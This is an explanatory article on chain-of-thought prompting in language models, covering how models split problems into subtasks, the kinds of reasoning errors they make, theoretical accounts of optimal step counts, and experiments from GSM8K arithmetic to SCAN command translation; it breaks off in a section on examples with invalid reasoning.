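# Whether chain-of-thought prompting makes language models choose the right subtasks, and where their reasoning steps fail

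## Prompts, chains of thought and subtasks

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. These steps are called the chain of thought. The technique dates from early 2022, and AI companies have since trained models that write such steps without being prompted to. A chain of thought usually splits a problem into smaller problems, or subtasks. The model can choose the wrong subtasks, make mistakes in suitable ones, or combine correct results badly, and it is hard to tell which happened from a wrong final answer alone.

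### How a model uses its own text

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. A program picks one of the candidates, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, where "the" now has the highest probability, 0.77. Repeating this produces sentences and eventually pages.

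A prompt is the text a person gives the model to start from. It can be a question alone, an instruction, or a question preceded by solved examples. Prompting changes only the text the model uses to make its next prediction, not its weights, which are the numbers set in training.

The model also bases that prediction on everything it has written since the prompt, which is why written steps matter. Once it has written "6 × 8 = 48", the 48 is part of its input, and a later step can use it without working it out again. A wrong result, such as 58, would also become part of the input. Each run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, point out that the model can exceed this limit only by producing a token and feeding it back in. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive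 Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that doing so widens the range of problems such a model can solve.

Models can depend heavily on their written steps. When He and colleagues erased the chains of thought of openly available models before the final answer, accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Part of the drop might occur because these models normally answer after a long chain and do worse without one, whatever it contains. But a drop that large is hard to explain if the models don't use the text to reach their answers.

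### Worked examples, a bare instruction, and training

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) introduced the original form of the technique. It builds on few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question; zero-shot prompting leaves them out. An ordinary example would give a problem (Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3) and its answer, 11. The paper's example also included the steps, that two cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new problem was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after ordinary examples, but after examples with steps it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

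Worked examples show a model something about how to split a problem, at least for problems of the same type. Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed them in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022). They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, then gave the model the question and its own response with a second prompt asking for the answer. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics word problems. The instruction made little difference on two easier sets that don't need several steps.

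Any splitting in those answers came from the model, because the prompt contained no example of it. Prompts with eight worked examples still did better, scoring 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. The gap is at best a loose measure of the value of having a person show how to split the problem, because examples also show the model what kind of task it faces and what form the answer should take. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that this is most of what examples contribute. Kojima and colleagues did find that worked examples helped less when they came from a different type of question than the one being asked.

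Reasoning models write a long chain of thought without needing examples or an instruction, because they have been trained to do so, usually by reinforcement learning (which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward). OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely adopted reasoning model, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), training taught o1 to break tricky steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and switch approach when one wasn't working. This is the developer's description of what the chains look like, not a measurement. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) treat the full release of o1 in December 2024 as the turning point for the field.

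Language models now usually produce chains of thought without being prompted to. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models whose chain of thought users cannot switch off. Telling a model not to deliberate doesn't work reliably either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that this instruction failed to stop Fable 5.2 from deliberating at medium effort and above, where effort is the setting for how much work the model does. Google's *Gemini thinking* covers twelve models of the 2.5 and 3 series, eleven of which reason by default. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort settings from "low" to "max", with no "none".

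This changes what a prompt needs to include. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written around the earlier GPT-5.5, advises developers to state the goal and constraints without laying out every step. It is also harder to inspect how these models divide up a problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the raw chain of thought and offer summaries at most. Anthropic has a separate model write its summaries. Outsiders therefore see at most a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the step that failed.

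### Who chooses the subtasks

A subtask is a smaller problem whose answer is meant to help solve the whole. A decomposition is the set of subtasks for a problem, with their order and the way they depend on one another. Take a small example:

> A baker makes 6 trays of 8 rolls and sells 5 bags of 2 rolls. How many rolls are left?

One decomposition has two subtasks, finding how many rolls were baked (48) and how many were sold (10). Subtracting the second result from the first combines them and gives 38.

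A model that writes "6 × 8 = 48, 5 × 2 = 10, 48 − 10 = 38" has decomposed the problem implicitly, because the reader has to infer the subtasks from the arithmetic. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) classifies ordinary chain-of-thought prompting as implicit decomposition. In explicit decomposition, the model first lists what it needs to find and then finds it. In least-to-most prompting, for example, the model breaks the problem into simpler questions and answers them in sequence, with earlier answers available to later ones. Plan-and-Solve prompting replaces the general instruction to think step by step with a request to write a plan and then carry it out.

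A reader can check an explicit plan before the model starts any arithmetic. Planning also seems to help the model somewhat. *Plan-and-Solve* reported fewer missing steps, though the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that planning does not guarantee a correct result. Another survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes methods that complete the plan before acting from methods that extend or revise it along the way.

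The long chains of thought that reasoning models produce don't fit cleanly on either side of this distinction. A sample in Anthropic's documentation begins with a statement that the question has two parts and that the simpler one should come first, which is a short but explicit decomposition. The same chain could continue for pages without naming another subtask.

A person can also choose the subtasks in advance. Yang and colleagues give the example of software development, where designers of AI systems have imposed the traditional sequence of design, coding, code completion, review and testing. The model then doesn't have to plan the subtasks, and results vary less, but the rigid scheme may not suit the case. Often a person sets the outline and the model fills in the details.

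A fixed decomposition is useful for research because it removes one source of failure. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long tasks made of simple steps, put the solution strategy in the prompt to test execution separately from planning. But if a person supplied the subtasks, a high score is no evidence that the model could have found them.

### Three kinds of error

A decomposition error is a failure in which the subtasks are wrong, missing, irrelevant or badly ordered. In an execution error, the model carries out a suitable subtask wrongly. In a joining error, it answers the subtasks correctly but gives a final answer that does not follow from them. All three can produce the same wrong number of rolls:

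| | What the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 6 × 8 = 48 baked; 5 × 2 = 10 sold; 48 − 10 = 38 | 38 |
| Decomposition error | 6 × 8 = 48 baked, so 48 are left | 48 |
| Execution error | 6 × 8 = 58 baked; 5 × 2 = 10 sold; 58 − 10 = 48 | 48 |
| Joining error | 6 × 8 = 48 baked; 5 × 2 = 10 sold, so 48 are left | 48 |

The boundaries between these types of error depend partly on how the subtasks are counted. A mistake in the final subtraction is an execution error if the subtraction counts as a third subtask, and a joining error if there are only two. Published schemes also classify errors differently. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) separates bad decomposition from errors in solving the subtasks, but its remaining category is reasoning that runs on too long, which is not quite a joining error. Percentages from different studies therefore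 can't be compared without checking what each study counted.

### What makes subtasks the right ones

At a minimum, the subtasks should be sufficient, meaning that if the model answers all of them correctly, the answer to the whole problem should follow. The number of rolls baked is not sufficient without the number sold. But subtasks can be sufficient without making the problem any easier, as when the only subtask is "Find how many rolls are left," which restates the question.

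Each subtask should also be within the model's ability, so the right decomposition depends on the model. A model that reliably multiplies 6 by 8 may still need to split 647 × 389 into smaller products. This makes execution errors somewhat hard to separate from errors in choosing subtasks. If a model attempts the larger multiplication in one step and gets it wrong, that counts as an execution error, but a finer decomposition might have prevented it.

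The decomposition must also have no needless parts and a workable order. Working out how many bags the baker could have filled adds a chance of error without helping to find the answer. The two multiplications can be done in either order, but the subtraction must come after both. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which examines failures of AI systems on long tasks, similarly describes bad plans as incorrect, incomplete, poorly ordered or inefficient. It adds that bad order does more harm as tasks get longer, because later steps build on earlier ones and there are fewer chances to recover.

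These requirements can conflict. Smaller subtasks are easier, but there are more of them and more results to pass along. *LEAD* examined the extreme case, in which every step goes to a separate run of the model with almost no context. Some splitting was necessary for stable performance on long tasks, but splitting this strictly made local errors irreversible, because no later step had the information needed to detect them.

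A problem can also have several good decompositions. Ten rolls are one tray and 2 rolls, so the baker has 5 trays minus 2 rolls, which is again 38. A grader who compared this solution with a single reference solution, subtask by subtask, would wrongly mark it down.

### Why the final answer is not enough

Most tests of language models score only the final answer. For the baker's rolls, such a test would mark 48 as wrong but wouldn't show which of the three errors produced it. It can also miss errors. If the model writes 6 × 8 = 58 and 5 × 2 = 20, the two errors cancel and it still gets the correct answer, 38. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in a correct answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence.

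Telling the errors apart usually requires reading the steps. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) reports a manual classification of 169 answers to GSM8K problems that had been marked wrong. A conventional model wrote a plan for each problem, and a diffusion language model, which fills in a passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, used the plan to produce the answer. In 100 cases (59.2%) the plan was right but the arithmetic was wrong. In 27 (16.0%) the plan misled the model. Another 31 had no reasoning error but gave the right answer in the wrong format. Because one model planned and another calculated, these shares may be a poor guide to the errors of a model that does both.

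A second approach is to alter the plan and measure the change in accuracy. In the same study, plans with a wrong strategy lowered accuracy by 16.3 percentage points, while plans with altered numbers lowered it by only 1.1. The model evidently took its strategy from the plan and mostly got its numbers elsewhere, presumably from the question. Reading the steps alone might not have revealed this, because a chain of thought is not always faithful, meaning it does not always reflect what produced the answer.

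## How writing out steps splits a problem

Answering in steps can replace one hard choice with several easier ones. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) express this idea as a formula, treating a question as a choice among N possible answers and a chain of thought as a series of smaller choices leading to one of them.

Suppose a model must pick one square on a 64-by-64 grid. It could name the square directly, which is one choice among 4,096 options. It could also name the row and then the column, which is two choices among 64 options each. Or it could name a quarter of the grid, then a quarter of that quarter, and so on, reaching the square after six choices among 4 options each.

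### Why one large choice is harder

According to Nadgir and colleagues, the error rate of a direct choice grows as N^(2/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension of the input, roughly the number of independent ways questions can vary. Two effects each contribute a factor of N^(1/d).

First, having more possible answers leaves fewer training examples for each. If D examples are shared equally among N answers, each answer has D/N of them, so a new question lies further from the nearest training question with the same answer. In d dimensions, that distance grows as N^(1/d). Second, the regions of the input space that belong to different answers lie closer together, so the model's probabilities have to change faster between regions, again by a factor of N^(1/d).

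The argument is somewhat idealised because it assumes that the probabilities change only as fast as the crowding requires. The paper's first test used an image classifier and photographs that the researchers regrouped into different numbers of classes. Error rose as a power of the number of classes when each class contained similar things, but stayed roughly flat when the classes were random mixtures, a case the theory doesn't cover. The fitted curve implied a d of about 6.5, which the paper calls close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5, though it falls outside that range.

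### Equal splits and the best number of options

Now suppose a chain has n steps, with m_1 options at the first, m_2 at the second and so on, and that every sequence of choices leads to a different answer. The numbers of options then multiply to N. The chance of at least one wrong choice is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step. Leaving out a constant that is the same throughout, the error of the chain is therefore at most

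m_1^(2/d) + m_2^(2/d) + … + m_n^(2/d).

The error of a direct answer is N^(2/d), the product of the same terms. Splitting the problem replaces this product with a sum, which is much smaller for large problems.

Equal splits are best because positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal. For example, 4 × 4 and 2 × 8 both equal 16, but 4 + 4 is less than 2 + 8. So for any given number of steps, each step should have the same number of options, m.

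A chain with m options at every step needs ln N / ln m steps, so the bound becomes ln N × m^(2/d) / ln m. A larger m means fewer steps but a harder choice at each one. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives ln m = d/2, so the best number of options per step is e^(d/2). This doesn't depend on N, so a larger problem is best split into more steps of the same size, with (2/d) ln N steps in total.

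With d = 3, the best step has about 4.5 options, and a problem with 4,096 answers needs between five and six steps. The table compares five ways of choosing a square on the grid. Its last column gives relative sizes, not percentages.

| How the model chooses | Calculation | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among 4,096 | 4,096^(2/3) | 256 |
| One among 2, then one among 2,048 | 1.6 + 161.3 | about 163 |
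| Two choices among 64 | 2 × 16 | 32 |
| Six choices among 4 | 6 × 2.52 | about 15 |
| Twelve choices among 2 | 12 × 1.59 | about 19 |

The uneven split helps little because the second choice is still nearly as hard as the whole problem after the first has picked half the grid. Twelve yes-or-no choices do worse than six choices among four options because the extra steps add more error than they remove.

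Splitting a small problem at all can raise the bound. When d is 3 and there are only 4 possible answers, one direct choice has a bound of 4^(2/3), or about 2.5, while two choices between 2 options each have a total bound of about 3.2. For this value of d, two equal steps improve on one only if there are more than 8 possible answers.

These results are very sensitive to d. At d = 20, the best number of options per step is about 22,000, and splitting a choice among 4,096 answers into steps would only raise the bound. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that d is difficult to estimate for a real task, so developers can't yet use the formula to decide how many steps to ask for.

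### Tests of the formula, and what it leaves out

The closest tests used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on artificial logic problems. Error was lowest when every step had the same number of options. The researchers also made chains longer than necessary by adding redundant routes to each answer. As the formula predicts, the extra length raised error when each step had few options and lowered it when each step had many.

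They then tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school and competition mathematics, and DeepSeek-V3 on problems from the AIME exam. They varied the length of the answers with five instructions, which ranged from showing only the important steps to checking every step twice. Error was usually lowest at an intermediate length, although no length was clearly best for the hardest AIME problems. The authors don't regard this result as definitive. It is also fairly weak evidence about splitting, because the instructions for longer answers asked mostly for explanations and checks, which don't divide a problem any further.

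A more basic limit, also stated in the paper, is that the theory assumes a model can already tell which next steps are plausible. It covers only the error of picking the wrong one. On the grid, the quarters are there to choose from. In the problem of the baker's rolls, a model has to realise that it needs the number sold, and if it never considers that subtask, the theory doesn't apply. The formula helps explain why a good decomposition reduces error, but not how a model finds one. The theory also treats each step as a single token, whereas a subtask usually takes many.

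Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, account for the difficulty of choosing the next step. They imagine a model that learns by filling in a table. If an answer depends on five quantities with ten possible values each, answering directly requires a table of 100,000 rows. Combining two quantities at a time requires only 100 rows for each calculation, plus a separate table for deciding which calculation comes next.

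In school mathematics, choosing the next step can take very few rules. Researchers sampled 50 problems from GSM8K and found that 49 could be solved with the simple rule of picking an equation with only one unknown and solving it. The Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, seems to have no comparable rule. A single chain of thought did badly on this game, and a search over several possible next steps did much better. How hard it is to find a decomposition therefore depends a good deal on the type of problem.

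### Tasks that need a middle step

Intermediate steps can also determine whether a model learns a task at all. *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable* (Yang, Li and Wipf, 2025) studies this with parity problems. The input is a list of zeros and ones in which only certain positions matter. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and the model has to work out the rule from examples.

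A learner that adds up a fixed set of features of the input provably cannot learn every such rule once the list is long enough, however many examples it gets. The same type of learner succeeds if the examples include a middle step that copies the relevant digits and blanks out the rest. This step shows which positions matter, and the remaining calculation is the same for every rule.

"Unlearnable" here means unlearnable for that type of learner. Solving a system of linear equations recovers the relevant positions from a modest number of examples if all their answers are correct. If some answers are wrong, the problem seems truly hard, and the best known algorithm takes close to exponential time, according to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026).

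Yang, Li and Wipf also tested GPT-4o, giving it 100 examples of each rule with lists of ten digits. When four positions mattered, it answered 54% of new cases correctly without the middle step, barely better than guessing, and 94% with it. When all ten mattered, there was nothing to blank out, so the middle step just repeated the input, and GPT-4o scored 51% without it and 50% with it. The researchers had written the middle step into the examples, so GPT-4o didn't have to find it.

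The same paper proves that the number of examples needed depends on the hardest step. To check this, the researchers composed up to eight simple operations on two integers and varied how many a single step could combine. GPT-4o solved 56% of problems with eight operations when the examples showed every operation separately, but only 35% of problems with two operations when the examples merged both into one step. This fits the uneven split of the grid, where the choice among 2,048 accounted for nearly all the error.

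When the examples showed each operation separately, success also fell as the number of operations grew, from 97% with one to 56% with eight. The proof treats the number of steps as fixed, and according to the paper, errors could grow exponentially as that number increases.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, compared learners that see complete chains in training with learners that see only the final answers. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the length of the chain when learners see complete chains, but it can grow in proportion to the length when they see only the answers. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly finds that the same measure of difficulty governs learning a whole chain and learning one next step.

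These proofs are compatible with the warning about compounding errors because the two rest on different assumptions. Hanneke and colleagues assume that a single rule, from a class of limited complexity, generates every step, and that the training chains follow it exactly. Yang, Li and Wipf fit a separate predictor for each step, and an error in one can grow as it passes through the next.

Real training data doesn't exactly fit either set of assumptions, but complete chains have an advantage there too. When Kang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on GSM8K, 1,000 worked solutions produced higher accuracy than 7,000 problems with only answers. A worked solution contains much more information than an answer, though, so the larger set didn't contain seven times as much information.

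### Why accuracy peaks at a certain length

If smaller steps are easier but more steps bring more chances of error, accuracy should peak at an intermediate number of steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When More is Less* by training small GPT-2 models to work out long sums in steps of different sizes. For sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Accuracy also fell when chains were too short. Because the researchers controlled how finely the model divided each sum, this is better evidence about splitting than a comparison of long and short answers.

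In their explanation, a model has to do two things at each step: write down the right sub-question and answer it correctly. If s is the error rate for sub-questions and E the error rate for their answers, then the accuracy of a chain with n steps is proportional to

[(1 − s) × (1 − E)]^n.

An error in a sub-question is a decomposition error, and an error in its answer is an execution error. Adding steps lowers execution error because each step covers less of the problem, but each added step is another sub-question to get right.

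In the simplest version of the theory, E is T/(nM), where T is the number of additions and M is how many the model can handle in one step. The part of the formula that comes from execution errors, (1 − T/(nM))^n, then keeps rising as n grows, so the eventual decline with longer chains comes entirely from decomposition errors. In Nadgir and colleagues' theory, the model can always identify the plausible options, and the decline comes from having to make too many choices. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* gives another equation, for errors that carry over from step to step.

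Wu and colleagues' formula implies that the best number of steps rises with the difficulty of the problem and falls with the ability of the model. They found both patterns in Qwen2.5 models. On hard competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was most accurate when its solutions had 14 steps, and the 72-billion-parameter model when they had 4. Each figure is based on 30 questions, with 60 solutions per question.

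These patterns don't establish why the peak exists. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) attributes the best length to a balance in training between underfitting with short chains and overfitting with long ones. It also predicts longer chains for harder problems and shorter ones for more capable models.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several chains that the same reasoning model had written for the same question. The shortest were up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. But a model may write a long chain because it is already struggling, so making it stop earlier might not help. Asking for brevity can also reduce accuracy. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tried 31 prompts that asked for different styles, such as bullet points or only numbers, and nearly all of them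 fell on the same curve, along which shorter chains were less accurate.

A model can apparently learn through training how finely to divide a familiar type of problem, without anyone specifying it. When Wu and colleagues rewarded their addition model for correct answers, it gradually moved towards chains of five steps, the most accurate length available to it. This was a simple case, though, because the model only had to choose among a few step sizes it had already seen.

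### Decisions, copying and inference inside Llama-2

The theories above describe a model's choices without examining its internal computations. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined those computations in Llama-2 7B while it solved short deduction problems about invented creatures. One problem is whether Max is bright, given that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus. The made-up words prevent the model from relying on facts it learned in training.

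The researchers divided each chain of thought into ten subtasks of three types. In five, the model decides what to write about next, for instance whether to begin with Max. In three, it copies a statement from the question, and in two, it infers something new, such as that Max is a tumpus. They expected a separate mechanism for each type.

The researchers examined the model's 1,024 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. To measure how much a head mattered, they replaced its output with an average taken from other problems, or restored its output after disrupting the rest. The three types of subtask (deciding, copying and inference) shared many heads, and the heads that mattered most for inference could also handle the other two. When the researchers kept only these heads and disabled the other 475 to 663, depending on the subtask, the model retained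 88% to 100% of its accuracy.

The first decision and the first inference were especially sensitive to the loss of attention heads. When choosing where to begin, the model has little information to guide it, whereas later decisions can follow from the creature it has just named. This may mean that the opening choice is the hardest part of the decomposition, but the experiment is a limited test of that because the prompt contained six worked examples with the same layout, so the model was following a plan it didn't have to invent.

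The study also found a change halfway through the model's layers. In the first half, heads mostly passed information between related words, such as "lempus" and "tumpus". The heads that wrote the answer to each subtask all appeared from the 16th layer onwards. Several of them wrote the same answer at once, taking it from the question, the steps written so far, or even the worked examples. For inferences, some heads took the answer from the model's own earlier steps, so the chain of thought was part of the computation, but the model also had other routes to the answer. The researchers traced these routes without switching them off, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

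Later work supports the finding that many components work together. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, studied Qwen2.5-0.5B on simple arithmetic word problems. They recorded the outputs of attention heads while the model wrote a chain of thought, then inserted those outputs into a run in which the model answered directly. Inserting one head's output at a time had no meaningful effect, but inserting the outputs of a selected set of heads together moved the model's answers towards those it gave after a chain of thought. Outputs recorded on a different problem had a weaker effect, and random values didn't produce the effect. Disabling the selected heads also made the model worse at producing answers.

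Dura and colleagues grouped their results by part of speech, such as verbs and numbers, and didn't separate decisions, copying and inference, so their study neither confirms nor revises what Dutta and colleagues found about those three types of subtask. Both models are also tiny by current standards. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a substantial gap between explaining simple behaviour in small models and explaining reasoning or planning in the most capable ones.

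## School arithmetic, command translation and block stacking

The worked examples in Dutta and colleagues' prompt already gave Llama-2 a plan, so it is unclear whether the model could have found one itself. The same doubt applies to most early research on chain-of-thought prompting. A model that solves a problem after seeing worked solutions to a few similar ones may have learned from them how to split such problems into steps, or it may be copying the split in the examples. It may also have already been able to split them and only needed a cue to write the steps down. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by testing models on school arithmetic, translating commands into actions, and planning how to stack blocks. Most of the experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, and newer models do far better on the arithmetic and the blocks.

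### Eight examples and the effect of model size

Wei and colleagues wrote step-by-step solutions to eight arithmetic problems and put these examples before every question in four sets of word problems. For comparison, they also tried the examples with only the answers. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters solved 17.9% of problems when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they included the steps. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 with extra training on GSM8K problems and a second model to check its answers.

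Smaller models gained nothing or got worse:

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |

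Wei and colleagues called the ability "emergent", meaning that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from small models' results. The small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, although PaLM had already tripled its score at 62 billion. This threshold applied to the models of that time. By 2025, Wu and colleagues were studying multi-step solutions that a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote for competition problems.

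The gain from chain-of-thought prompting also depended on whether a problem took more than one step. On single-operation problems, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without reasoning steps in the prompt's examples. On MultiArith, whose problems take several operations, including those steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Steps might help for reasons that have little to do with splitting the problem. They might produce the right equation, give the model more text over which to compute, or remind it of relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested each possibility on LaMDA, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K without steps and 14.3% with them. It scored 5.4% when the examples contained only an equation before the answer, 6.4% when they contained a row of dots as long as the equation, and 6.1% when the steps came after the answer. None of the substitutes helped, so the benefit seems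 to have come from writing the steps in words before the answer.

One of the paper's problems suggests why an equation alone wasn't enough. A ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. Asked for an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which mixes up minutes and points. (The left side equals 9, so LaMDA would have reached the correct answer by chance if it had done the arithmetic correctly.) When it wrote out steps, LaMDA calculated that the player scored 4 × 1.25 = 5 points in the second 20 minutes, then added the first 4. On easier sets of one-step and two-step problems, the equation alone did help.

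For arithmetic, it mattered fairly little who wrote the steps. Two other co-authors wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6%. It mattered more when the model had to track whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. Accuracy on that task ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the examples. For reversing a list of five items, two co-authors couldn't write a chain of thought that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. On list reversal, at least, the model evidently depended on a person to find a good way to split the task.

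### Missing steps and misread questions

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that had ended in a wrong answer on GSM8K and sorted them by what it would take to fix them. Correcting the arithmetic was enough to fix 8%. Another 16% had the right words but used the wrong numbers in the equations, and 22% were missing only one step. The remaining 54% had major problems, such as a misunderstood question or steps that didn't fit together.

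The missing steps are decomposition errors and the arithmetic mistakes are execution errors, but the largest group, misread questions, is hard to classify because a model that misreads a question will often choose the wrong subtasks. Arithmetic seems to have been a small part of the problem. When the researchers had a calculator redo every equation, the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

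In one problem, a customer orders $40 of groceries and also pays a 25% fee, $3 for delivery and a $4 tip. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM missed a step. It added the fee to get $50 and the delivery charge to get $53, but left out the tip. The 540-billion-parameter version included the tip and got $57. Of 45 errors by the smaller model, 18 were missing steps and 20 were misunderstandings, and the larger model fixed a substantial share of both. So larger models were better at splitting problems into steps, even with the same examples in the prompt.

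There is also evidence that a few examples taught the models very little about splitting problems into subtasks. Kojima and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 scored 41.3% on GSM8K with two worked examples, and 40.7% with no examples and the instruction to think step by step. With eight examples, it scored 8 points higher than with the instruction alone.

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) lists missing steps as one of the bare instruction's three main faults, along with calculation errors and misread questions. Its remedy was to ask the model for a plan first. A more detailed version of this prompt beat earlier prompts without examples across ten datasets, and did about as well as prompts with worked examples on several arithmetic sets. This suggests that models don't need examples to learn how to split school arithmetic problems into steps.

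GSM8K is now too easy to reveal much more. *Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (2024) reports accuracy above 97% using prompts designed to keep models from misreading questions. It identifies misreading as the main limit on chain-of-thought prompting and says earlier work neglected it.

### Splitting first and solving second

Least-to-most prompting separates choosing subtasks from solving them. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2023), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used two prompts. The first contains examples of problems split into smaller ones, followed by the new problem, and the model responds with a list of subproblems. The second contains examples of solved subproblems, and the model works through its list in order, then solves the original problem. The researchers add each answer to the prompt so that the model can build on it.

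Their most striking result is on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. One command in the paper is "look opposite right thrice after walk". "Opposite right" means turning right twice, and "after" means that the walking comes first. The first stage splits the command into "look opposite right", "look opposite right thrice" and "walk". The second stage then goes as follows:

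| Subproblem | Actions |
|---|---|
| look opposite right | TURN RIGHT, TURN RIGHT, LOOK |
| look opposite right thrice | the three actions above, done three times |
| walk | WALK |
| look opposite right thrice after walk | WALK, then the nine actions for the second subproblem |

In the hardest version of SCAN, the test commands need longer sequences of actions than the training commands. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 translated 99.7% of them correctly with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Both methods used the same 14 translation examples. Least-to-most prompting added eight examples of how to split a command, and the model then solved the parts one at a time. The model scored 16.7% when the examples included no steps, so chain-of-thought prompting alone did not improve its accuracy.

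The model mistranslated only 13 commands. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice", for instance by repeating an action nine times instead of twelve (three rounds of four). In the other seven, it translated "after" as if it were "and". In Zhou and colleagues' example of this second error, the model translated both halves of the command correctly but joined them in the wrong order.

The model had clearly learned a scheme that it could apply to new and longer commands. But people had devised the scheme, and it always fits because SCAN's grammar is small and regular. The same is true of a task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a list. When the examples had two and three words and the test lists had twelve, least-to-most prompting scored 74.0% and chain-of-thought prompting 31.8%. The model split every list correctly. It made most of its mistakes when adding a letter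 to the string so far. For example, it added "w" to "dte" and got "dte".

Least-to-most prompting helped much less with school arithmetic, which has no such fixed scheme. On GSM8K, it scored 62.4%, compared with 60.9% for chain-of-thought prompting. Its advantage was larger on problems that need at least five steps (45.2% against 39.1%), but it did slightly worse on two-step problems. The prompt contained a single example, which took two steps to solve.

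Zhou and colleagues also report that, when a person supplied the decomposition, the model could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems it had failed. They aren't surprised, because they think anyone who can break a maths problem into parts they can solve has essentially solved it. This is the most direct evidence from the period that choosing the subtasks was the hard part. It may overstate this difficulty somewhat, since a person who writes out the subproblems also interprets the question, which prevents misreadings.

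The examples didn't transfer well either. According to the paper, examples of how to split maths problems don't teach a model to split a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires finding out when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. Each new type of problem needs new examples, and a way of splitting problems can fail to carry over even within one type. The model therefore learned something closer to a method for one kind of problem than a general ability to find subtasks.

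### Examples with invalid reasoning

If a model learns to reason from worked examples, nonsensical examples should make it perform worse. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this with text-davinci-002 in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid solution is 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version says that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, that 10 + 35 = 45, and that 45 − 6 = 39 are left. The 6 doesn't come from the problem or the earlier steps, and only the final answer is right.

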